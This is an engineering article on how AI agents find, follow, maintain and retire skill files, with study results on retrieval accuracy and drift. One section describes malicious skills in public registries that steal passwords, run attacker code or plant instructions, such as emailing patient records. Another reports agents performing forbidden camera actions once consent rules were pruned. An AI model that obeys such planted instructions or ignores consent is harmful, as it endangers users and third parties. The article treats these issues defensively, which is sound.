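An agent can open a skill and still not follow it, so a check that looks only for an opened file could miss the error. On tasks where agents in Codex opened the skill both with and without the explicit instruction, the instruction still raised accuracy from 64% to 84%. One task asked for the *delta gap*, a number doctors use to interpret acid in the blood. The skill defined it as the anion gap (another blood measurement) minus 12. The agent read this rule, called it "unambiguous", and then used a more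 familiar formula that also subtracts the fall in bicarbonate. For a patient with an anion gap of 20 and bicarbonate 6 below normal, the skill's formula would give 8 and the familiar one would give 2.

Hua and colleagues then had a model compare traces of agents that were told to use the skill with traces of agents that were not, and rewrite the skill to prevent the mistakes. On 87 new tasks, the rewritten skills raised the accuracy of GLM-5.2 in Claude Code from 41% to 97% when it was not told to use a skill. Rewriting only the descriptions achieved about 85% of that gain. The new tasks used the same four groups of skills as the old ones, so they did not test the rewriting on an unfamiliar kind of work.

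A recurring job has an easier solution. The hospital group knows which skill its same-day list needs, so the harness should load that skill every time and tell the agent to apply it. The agent should have to search for a skill only when nobody anticipated the work.

### Searching a large collection

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, whose purpose-made skills are known to help, and gradually made the search for skills harder. They collected 34,198 public skills for the agents to search. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

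| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
| The task's own skills mixed with similar ones | 43.5% |
| The whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% |
| The whole collection, without the task's own skills | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The task's own skills added 20 points when the agent was required to load them, but less than 5 when it had to find them itself. The best search method put about two-thirds of the right skills among its top five results. Even then, the agent opened at least one skill in only 44% of runs.

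When the collection contained no purpose-made skill, two weaker models did slightly worse than with no skills. Kimi K2.5 fell from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen3.5 from 20.5% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills misled them, but differences this small could be due to chance.

Another test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 programming and system administration tasks not designed around skills. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% of them without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in the collection, and 65.5% when it first adapted those skills to the task. To adapt them, the agent tried the task, judged which skills had helped, and wrote a new skill from the useful parts. That extra attempt may account for some of the gain from adapting the skills.

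When SkillsBench's purpose-made skills were absent, adapting other skills didn't help Claude, whose pass rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. An agent can combine two skills that each contain half of a method, but it can't get a method from skills that don't contain it. The search tool should report when no skill fits. *SkillBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches 26,262 skills and returns nothing if none meets an explicit requirement of the task. The agent can then work without a skill or ask a person, and the team can use the failed searches to decide which skills to write next.

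### Why larger libraries are harder to use

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) varied only the size of the library. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini saw lists of 5 to 200 invented skills and had to name the right one for each task. They were right more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. This curve fits the results well:

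$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of skills, $\alpha$ is the accuracy in a small library, $\kappa$ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and $\gamma$ determines how steeply it falls. For GPT-4o-mini, $\alpha$ is about 0.97, $\kappa$ about 92 and $\gamma$ about 1.7, which gives an accuracy of 20% for 200 skills. Both models date from 2024, so the figure of 92 may not apply to today's models.

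The reason for the decline is probably more lasting. Large libraries are difficult mainly because they contain more skills that look alike. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 skills were ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points.

With libraries of 60 to 120 skills, choosing a group first and then a skill within it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Some groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", so some of the errors would have been harmless in practice.

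*Skill++* (2026) shows that adding skills to a library can make a model fail on requests it used to handle. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to pick five skills for each of 198 programming requests, and succeeded only if its picks included all three to five skills the request needed. As the library grew to 731 skills, the success rate fell from 92.5% to 36.4%. Of the 115 requests the model handled correctly when their skills first became available, 62 failed in the full library, although the skills they needed had not changed. In 46% of the errors, the model picked a similar new skill instead of the right one. In another 42%, it filled the five places with general or duplicate skills.

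In Skill-Use, by contrast, Han, Xu and colleagues found that when they increased the library from one skill to 30, most of the additional failures were runs in which the agent opened no skill. It rarely chose the wrong one. However, they had filled the library with random skills and let the agent open none, whereas Skill++ deliberately added similar skills and required five choices. A company's library probably comes to resemble the Skill++ library more closely as several teams write skills for related work.

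Showing the agent less text per skill can also help. In *SkillAlign* (2026), an agent with 1,000 skills completed 47.9% of simulated household tasks when it saw their full text and 72.1% when it saw compressed entries.

### What better search recovers

The registry SkillsMP grew from 1,727 skills to more than 4.1 million in about a year, according to *Skill-Venus* (2026), a report by a team at Ant Group. Skill-Venus lets an agent search for skills while it works, because the agent may discover only halfway through a task that it needs to repair a damaged spreadsheet. To train the search model, the team collected traces in which an agent searched for a skill, applied it and made visible progress.

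Across three agents, Skill-Venus raised average task scores by 6.3% over the general-purpose search model it was built on, and agents made 26.4% fewer searches. The table shows results for one agent, Qwen3.8-27B, searching 965,000 skills. Its score is the share of test points it earned.

| Skill access | Skill-Venus's own benchmark | SkillEval-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 68.8% |
| General-purpose search model | 62.6% | 73.4% |
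| Keyword search | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Skill-Venus | 71.5% | 73.5% |
| Right skills already installed | 82.5% | 81.5% |

On its own benchmark, Skill-Venus recovered 78% of the benefit of having the right skills installed, but ordinary keyword search recovered 76%. The team had chosen these tasks because skills helped with them. On SkillEval-v1, which other researchers built, Skill-Venus recovered 37%. Its advantage is that it does well on both benchmarks with relatively few searches, but installing the right skill in advance works much better.

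In Liu and colleagues' study, keyword search put only 27% of the right skills among the top five results, compared with 63% for search by meaning. But the Skill-Venus team suggests that keywords suit the short queries agents write in the middle of a task. A company could offer both methods and compare them on its own requests.

*SkillBuffBench* separates the value of a skill's content from the difficulty of finding it. Each agent attempts the same tasks with no skills, with hand-picked skills, and with a library from which it must choose. If $P_0$, $P_H$ and $P_L$ are the average scores in these three conditions, the share of the benefit that survives the search is

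$$\frac{P_L - P_0}{P_H - P_0}$$

In Liu and colleagues' study, the equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is (40.1 − 35.4) divided by (51.2 − 35.4), or about 30%.

The design also runs each condition with and without memory of earlier successes, because an agent that remembers how it did a task may no longer need the skill. It covers 11 models in four harnesses and logs which skills the harness offered, which the agent loaded and which it used. The version from November 2026 reports no results. The design has only four tasks, in materials science and biology, so the results would provide little evidence about other kinds of work, even with more than 3,000 runs.

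### Keeping similar skills apart

Skill++ also tested a remedy in which a model finds the existing skill most similar to each new one and rewrites the new skill's description to lead with what the existing skill doesn't offer. The model then adds which related work the new skill doesn't cover, and makes the skill's name more specific if it resembles another. With 731 skills, this raised the success rate from 36.4% to 76.3%. Rewriting each description from the skill's own text, without considering similar skills, reached only about 44%.

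Suppose the hospital group adds a skill for research data, with this entry:

```text
lab-data-cleaning: Converts laboratory results to common units.
```

An agent could easily open it for the same-day patient list. It might then relabel a dangerous 44 mmol/L as 44 mg/dL. A safer entry is:

```text
cleaning-research-lab-data: Converts units in bulk laboratory
datasets for research. Infers missing units from the spread of a
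hospital's results. Does not cover the same-day patient list or any
result that staff will use to treat a patient.
```

If two skills do the same job with the same inputs and stopping conditions, the team should find out why they differ and then merge them. A skill merged from the two claims handlers' rules about brown rings, for example, would need both handlers' conditions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on changing skill libraries, lists merging, splitting and pruning among the basic operations and includes rollback as part of governing a library. The team should keep the old versions so that it can roll back if the merged skill does worse.

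Two skills can also give incompatible instructions for the same case. The best solution is usually to narrow one of them so that they no longer overlap. Where that isn't possible, the team can set an order of precedence:

1. Safety and legal requirements override everything else.
2. The user's explicit instructions override a skill's defaults, such as the folder named in a template.
3. A skill for a specific case overrides a general one.
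4. If this doesn't settle the conflict, the agent stops and asks the skills' owners.

This order belongs in the instructions the agent always sees, because an agent that opens only one of the skills won't know there is a conflict. The order is based on reasoning, not experiments, so the team should test it on made-up conflicts.

### Measuring use

For each run, the log should show which skills the harness offered, which the agent opened, whether it completed the required steps and whether the result was acceptable. Suppose the library has the right skill for 90% of jobs, the agent opens it in 70% of those, and it follows the steps properly in 60% of the runs where it opens it. The skill then works as intended in

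$$0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.60 \approx 38\%$$

of jobs. Raising the opening rate to 95% would increase this to 51%, about as much as getting the agent to follow the steps 80% of the time. A new description is probably the cheaper of the two changes, so the team should try it first.

Usage alone doesn't show whether a skill is valuable. Li cites a benchmark in which agents used skills often without much benefit. An emergency procedure may go unopened for a year and still be worth keeping, so the team should ask its owner before removing it.

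The team also needs a set of test requests, each labeled with the correct skill. Some should be close to one skill's topic but need a different skill or none. Running the set before and after adding each skill would reveal the kind of problem that Skill++ found, in which a new skill is chosen for requests that an old one used to handle.

### Deciding what to admit

Some published skills are malicious and may steal passwords, run an attacker's code or give the agent harmful instructions. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 in a collection of about 150,000, or 0.27%. Both figures are probably too low, because people usually review only the skills that a scanner has flagged. Malicious skills may also disappear before anyone counts them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) left out 17% of the skills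 it first collected because their repositories no longer existed.

A rate of 0.27% sounds low, but a company that installed 50 skills at random would have about a 13% chance of getting at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0027)^{50} \approx 0.13$$

The risk also depends heavily on the source. According to SKILLLITE, Cisco reported in March 2026 that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the registry ClawHub, about 20% of its contents. *Technical Report* (2026) examined ClawHub and found that attackers often republish the same skill under new names, so one attack can produce many entries.

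A registry's own scan is not enough to catch all malicious skills. MalSkills found 262 previously unreported ones in three registries that claim to check for them. Scans may also flag harmless skills. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 46.8%, 23% and 6% of skills were marked suspicious in three marketplaces, and notes that this could mean either many malicious skills or many false positives. The worst skills may look ordinary. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 that hid a harmful payload behind apparently legitimate functions.

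A company should therefore have its own answers to three questions before it admits a skill.

Someone who does the job should review a skill's instructions, and an engineer should review its scripts. Neither should be the skill's author. Their approval should apply only to the exact version they read, because an update can make a harmless skill harmful.

Each important rule in a skill should have a source, such as an interview, a guideline or a set of past cases. For the laboratory skill, the biochemist should be able to trace every conversion factor and limit to its source. Sources also help people decide later whether a rule is out of date.

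**What may its scripts do?** The reviewers should list the files a script may read or change and the outside services it may contact, and the harness should block everything else. The laboratory script needs the hospitals' results, the table of factors and somewhere to write its output. It doesn't need the internet, so any attempt to connect would be blocked and would alert the data team.

Limits on scripts don't cover the text of SKILL.md, which could include an instruction to email patients' records to a stranger, so the agent's own permissions need limits too. An agent that prepares the same-day list should be able to message the hospitals' biochemists and doctors, but nobody outside the group.

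## Keeping skills current as practice, tools and models change

Reviewers approve one version of the laboratory skill, but that version can become less valid over time even if nobody edits it. This is called *drift*. A hospital may install new software, clinicians may agree on new limits for urgent results, or the group may switch to a model that works better without the instructions.

### Three causes of drift

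| Cause | Example from the laboratory skill | Usual signal | How it can happen without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data formats change | A hospital's new software renames the column for units | The script stops with an error | The column keeps its name but now holds something else, such as the time a sample arrived instead of the time staff took it |
| Accepted practice changes | Clinicians adopt a new limit for urgent results | A new guideline, or a biochemist who overrules the skill | The agent applies the old limit correctly and passes every check |
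| Models improve | A new model finds better evidence about a doubtful result than the skill asks for | The skill's gain in a paired test shrinks or turns negative | Nobody runs the agent without the skill |

Li also mentions changes in an agent's tasks and safety constraints, which a team can treat the same way as changes in practice.

Of these changes, a change in practice is the hardest to detect from inside the system. The author based the skill and its checks on the same practice, so both go out of date together and the skill still passes its checks. Somebody has to compare both with what practitioners do now.

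### How fast rules go out of date

XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a language that imposed more structure on the rules.

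XCON's rules had to keep up with Digital's changes to its product catalogue. Medical practice changes more slowly. In 2014 García and Sanabria checked 113 recommendations from four clinical guidelines against later research. They found that 92% were still valid after one year, 81.3% after three years, and 77.8% after four. Finding the changes took a lot of work, since only 69 of the 39,136 references the researchers retrieved were key.

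Other studies give different rates. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* estimates that half of 17 US guidelines were out of date within 5.8 years, and recommends reassessing guidelines every three years. Knowledge changed much faster during the pandemic. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* reports a median life of 739 days for 1,182 recommendations, and 354 days for those about interventions.

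A skill that relies on several recommendations goes out of date sooner than any one of them. If it uses ten, and each has a 92% chance of surviving the first year independently of the others, the chance that all ten survive is

$$0.92^{10} \approx 0.43$$

After three years, the chance that nothing has changed is about 13%. The real chance is probably higher, because recommendations on one subject tend to change together, but a skill of any length is likely to need a correction within a few years.

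A skill can also be out of date even when it matches the latest guideline. *Updated recommendations* looked at nine guidelines revised by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. Some of the old recommendations had probably been wrong for years before they were revised.

### Ripple-down rules

Correcting one rule can break cases that the old version handled well. Compton and Jansen met this problem while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for a clinical laboratory. In 1988 they proposed *ripple-down rules*, a method in which every correction is an exception to the rule that went wrong:

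1. An expert sees a case that the system got wrong and gives the right answer.
2. The expert names something about the case that justifies this answer.
3. The system adds it as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer.
4. The system checks the exception against stored cases that the old rule got right. If the exception would also apply to one of these, the expert has to name a feature that separates the two cases.
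5. The system stores the new case, so that it can test later changes.

The insurer's rule about brown rings could have developed this way. Suppose the skill starts with one rule, which is to pay any claim for a sudden leak.

| Case | Answer from the rules so far | Handler's answer | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a house with brown rings on the ceiling and no earlier leak | Pay | Send a surveyor | The photographs show brown rings |
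| B: like A, but with an earlier leak in the same room | Send a surveyor | Pay | The records show an earlier leak in the same room |
| C: like B, but the customer repainted the ceiling after the earlier leak | Pay | Send a surveyor | The customer has repainted since |
| D: a flat with brown rings, where water came from the flat above | Send a surveyor | Pay | The water came from a neighbour's flat |

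In case D, the handler might first justify paying by saying that the plumber's invoice is in order. But the invoice in case A was in order too, so this exception would make the insurer pay claim A without a survey. The system shows the handler case A and asks what is different. The handler then mentions the flat above. The finished rules look like this:

```text
Sudden leak: pay.
  EXCEPT brown rings in the photographs: send a surveyor. (case A)
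    EXCEPT earlier leak in the same room: pay. (case B)
      EXCEPT ceiling repainted since then: send a surveyor. (case C)
    EXCEPT water came from a neighbour's flat: pay. (case D)
```

The method requires little work from the expert, who only has to explain one decision at a time. Compton and Jansen believed that experts partly make up their explanations to justify a conclusion, and that such an explanation holds only in the context where it was given. Attaching each exception to one rule limits the expert's explanation to that context.

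An agent reads a prose skill as a whole, so a new sentence about flats could also affect how it handles houses. The insurer should rerun every stored case after each edit, including those that seem unrelated.

*SKILL-KD* (2026) shows that a model can make skills worse by editing them repeatedly without seeing the earlier cases. One skill covered how to copy numbers from documents. Each edit was reasonable for the latest case, but the rule kept changing. When another agent traced the edits back to their cases, it found two separate rules: leave out units that the question already specifies, and keep currency symbols that appear in the document. In other skills, edits added incidental details or overwrote useful advice.

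Ripple-down rules work best when the experts' standards stay the same. If the insurer decides to survey every leak in a flat, the stored answer to case D becomes wrong and will make the new rule look wrong instead. Each stored case needs a date and a reason so that the owner can tell whether the skill is broken or the test is outdated.

### Software skills that go stale without an error

Duan, Shi and colleagues (August 2026) tested in *Repo2Skill-Evo* whether agents can update skills when the software those skills describe changes. They call the problem *silent staleness* because an agent can still find and load an outdated skill, and nothing marks it as outdated.

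The test covers 105 new releases of 57 software projects. For each release, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately wrote skills for the old version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. The researchers then identified every line that the official record of changes showed to be obsolete, 12,217 in total, with a median of 92 per release. An agent received the old skills and the record of changes, and had 50 turns to make the updates.

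If $G$ is the set of obsolete lines and $R$ the set of old lines that the agent removed or changed, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap R|}{|G| + |R|}$$

For example, if 92 lines are obsolete and the agent changes 100 lines, 70 of them obsolete, it scores 140/192, or 73%. The table shows averages over three runs per release.

| Model | F1 | Share of its changes that hit obsolete lines | Affected files it found | Lines changed per obsolete line |
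|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% | 0.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2 Pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% | 0.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% | 0.3 |

GPT-5.4 caught about 75% of the obsolete lines, more than any other model, but it also rewrote a lot of text that was still valid. MiniMax changed too little and caught 23%. It ran out of turns in more than two-thirds of its runs, so more turns might have helped. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to look at raised the average score only from 33% to 45%. Choosing the right lines within a file was also difficult.

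Newer models would probably score higher. But the test was easier than real maintenance in one respect, because the agents knew about the release and had the full list of changes. In daily use, often nobody has asked for a stale skill to be updated. The researchers picked releases likely to affect the skills, so the results don't show how often an ordinary release makes a skill stale. They also didn't test whether the updated skills helped agents do their work.

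### Watching a skill's assumptions

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a monitor released in May 2026 that looks for stale skills before they cause a failure. A model reads the skill and lists the skill's assumptions about its environment, such as a package version or a web address. It marks each one as *operational* if the skill depends on it and *incidental* if not. For example, a version number is operational in an installation command but incidental in a comment. SkillGuard then checks only the operational items against sources such as package registries.

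The researchers tested it on 281 cases in which a change mattered to the skill and 599 in which nothing important had changed. Some of the 599 included a new version number or address that made no difference.

| Test | Stale cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard with the best of five models, given a list of known changes | 76% | 0 of 599 |
| The same kind of checks without sorting the items first | 30% | 40% |
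| SkillGuard on 49 real skills, with no list of changes | 12 of 22 | 2 of 27 |

The detection rate depends heavily on the model, and the weakest of the five found only 24% of known changes. In the trial on real skills, which is the closest to daily use, reviewers later decided that both false alarms were real problems, though Fan and colleagues kept the original count. The misses are more worrying, because ten of the 35 skills that SkillGuard did not flag (29%) were stale. A skill that passes may still need a test in a working copy of its environment.

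Knowing exactly what had changed made repairs much more likely to succeed. A model told only that a skill was stale repaired it in 10% of cases, compared with 78% when it had SkillGuard's record of the broken assumption. A plain description of the change succeeded in 60% of cases and a method with three rounds of self-correction in 80%, but neither result differed significantly from 78%. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, which doesn't prove that the skill worked. SkillGuard also did badly when a whole procedure had changed, and repaired none of three skills that needed a new way of logging in.

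No registry lists changes in how biochemists judge a result, so this kind of monitoring mostly covers tools. A team can still monitor practice by writing down what each rule assumes about it and asking a person to check those assumptions.

### Testing skills again and again

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, August 2026) proposed treating a skill's tests like those of a computer program. The skill's author stores test cases in the skill's folder. When someone edits the skill, quick scans check the text for problems, and a live test can run the agent with and without the skill. The live test also runs on a schedule after a model update. The test cases should include requests that name the skill, requests that only describe the need, and requests for which the agent should not use the skill.

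Kevin and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA tried this on 58 skills with 947 paired cases, each run with and without the skill. The average score for achieving the user's goal was 0.47 without the skill and 0.69 with it. On an overall score combining six measures, the skill helped in 689 cases, made no difference in 171 and did harm in 87. The overall score is biased towards skills, because one of its measures gives credit for opening the skill, which an agent can't do in the run without it.

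Measuring how much a skill helped required running it, because neither a structural score nor a model's rating of the writing correlated detectably with the benefit. In live tests, a skill's value also changed with the model. Without skills, GPT-5.5 did much better in the Codex harness than earlier models did, so the measured gain from skills shrank, although its scores with skills stayed high.

The main drawback is the number of runs required. Testing one agent with and without each skill in a library of 200, with 20 cases per skill and three attempts per case, takes 24,000 runs. Kevin and colleagues therefore reserve live tests for important changes, risky skills and model updates. They have not followed a library through a series of model updates, so their approach remains a proposal supported by one round of measurements.

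### When to retire a skill

A skill may stop improving the agent's results because the model has outgrown it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Gain* that the gain is also zero when the agent fails both with and without the skill. The scores in this table are invented.

| Situation | With the skill | Without it | Gain | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill works | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Keep it |
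| The model no longer needs it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Retire it for this model |
| Neither the model nor the skill is good enough | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Repair it |

Wang and colleagues compared two rules for retiring skills. One, which comes from earlier research, retires a skill when the skill's gain is within 0.10 of zero. The other retires it when the agent scores at least 0.80 without it. They judged each skill on one task and used a different task to check whether it needed repair. Of the skills that needed repair, the rule based on gain wrongly retired 45%, while the rule based on the unaided score retired 14%. These percentages come from only 29 decisions.

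A high score without the skill may mean that the task was too easy. Wang and colleagues guard against this by requiring that at least one other model does better on the task with the skill. Only about half of the high-scoring tasks met this condition. They also found that testing a skill on several tasks is better than repeating one task. They estimate that running three tasks once each would misclassify 11% of skills, compared with 16% for running one task three times.

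The researchers deleted 18 SkillsBench skills that the unaided score had marked for retirement, and performance didn't change detectably. Deleting every skill lowered performance by 19 points. But deleting skills chosen by the gain rule also caused no detectable loss, so the experiment doesn't show that one rule is safer than the other in practice.

A verdict on a skill for one model may be wrong for another. Across four models, 37% of skills received contradictory verdicts. A retired skill should therefore stay in the library, hidden only from the models that don't need it. *Selm* (2026) describes a stricter system that moves retired skills to a "graveyard" and prevents them from returning under the same name. This makes sense for skills that never worked, but a company that switches to a cheaper model may need some of its old skills back.

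Good results in the past don't guarantee that a skill will stay useful either. *SkillForge* (2026) describes a system that trains a model and manages its skills at the same time. More than half of the skills the system retired had previously counted as stable.

Safety rules need a different test, because agents can complete ordinary tasks without them. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026), in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, studied 12 skills for controlling devices such as home cameras. An automatic procedure deleted each instruction that an agent didn't need for ordinary, authorised tasks. It removed more than 94% of the instructions, including rules requiring residents' consent before the agent turned on a camera, and the agents still completed the authorised tasks. But when the researchers withdrew consent or changed another required condition, the four models tested each carried out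 between 43 and 108 of 108 forbidden actions, compared with between 0 and 36 when they had the full skills.

The authorised tasks could not reveal this danger, because everyone had consented in all of them. Similarly, the rule about contacting a biochemist would look useless if the laboratory skill were tested without an ambiguous result, such as a glucose of 44 mmol/L. Before deleting a safety rule, the team should test a case in which the rule forbids what the agent would otherwise do. The team could also move the rule into code. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, a check just before each action stopped every forbidden action, though one model then completed too few of the authorised tasks.

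### A maintenance procedure

These findings suggest a routine with six parts. Nobody has tested the whole routine, but each part deals with a problem described above.

1. **A named owner.** One person answers for the skill and has time set aside for it. For the laboratory skill, this should be a biochemist, with an engineer responsible for the script.
2. **Dated sources.** Beside the source of each important rule, the team records when someone last checked it.
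3. **Stored test cases.** The team keeps each case that led to a correction, with the right answer, the reason and the date. It also keeps cases in which the agent should stop or leave the skill unopened.
4. **Triggers for review.** Certain events start a review at once, and a date starts one if nothing else does.
5. **Reapproval by a practitioner.** After any change to a rule, someone who does the job sees the old wording, the new wording and every stored case whose answer has changed.
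6. **A test without the skill after each model change.** The team runs the stored cases with and without the skill, then keeps, repairs or retires it.

The table shows how this might look for the laboratory skill.

| Part of the skill | Source | What starts a review |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion factors | A reference table that a biochemist has checked | A wrong answer on a result that the biochemist converted by hand |
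| Limits of 50 and 450 mg/dL | Osher and Kost's figures for US hospitals | A new guideline, or a biochemist who repeatedly overrules the limits |
| Format of each hospital's file | That hospital's data team | A script error, notice of new software, or more than five corrected units in a day |
| Whom to contact about a doubtful result | The hospital's duty list | A message that fails or gets no reply |

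The length of time between routine reviews determines how many outdated rules are in use. If a share $\lambda$ of the rules goes out of date each year and the team reviews them every $T$ years, the average share that is out of date is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If 8% goes out of date each year, as in the first year of the guideline study, the average share out of date at any time is about 4% with annual reviews and 12% with reviews every three years. Yearly reviews seem reasonable for a skill that affects patients, while a skill for formatting reports probably doesn't need review until something breaks.

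### Who will notice that practice has moved

The routine depends on practitioners who can tell when a rule is wrong. But if agents do most of the work, practitioners see fewer cases and may lose some of the skill they need to correct the agents. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence of lost skill, and warns that the study was not randomised and compared only the three months before with the three months after. The patients may have differed between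 the two periods, or something else may have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
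|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last periods. The trial had few doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 20 examinations in the last period, so it could have missed a small decline.

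The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Practitioners at a company that keeps using its agents could still lose skill, because they would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. However, Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after their hospital introduced AI.

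None of these studies tested what happens when an agent does the whole job. A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still handles the instrument and looks at the screen. A claims handler who sees only the claims that an agent escalates gets much less practice, so the loss of skill could be greater. To notice that practice has changed, the handler has to keep up old skills and also come across new kinds of cases and hear how colleagues elsewhere deal with them.

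One precaution is for practitioners to keep doing a random sample of the work themselves. Suppose a change in building materials makes the rule about brown rings wrong for 5% of claims. If the handlers decide 50 random claims a month without the agent, the chance that they see at least one affected claim in a month is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

With ten claims a month, it is about 40%. The handlers should record their decisions before they see the agent's, since they might otherwise accept a plausible answer without thinking it through. When the two differ, the skill's owner should find out why and store the claim as a new test case.
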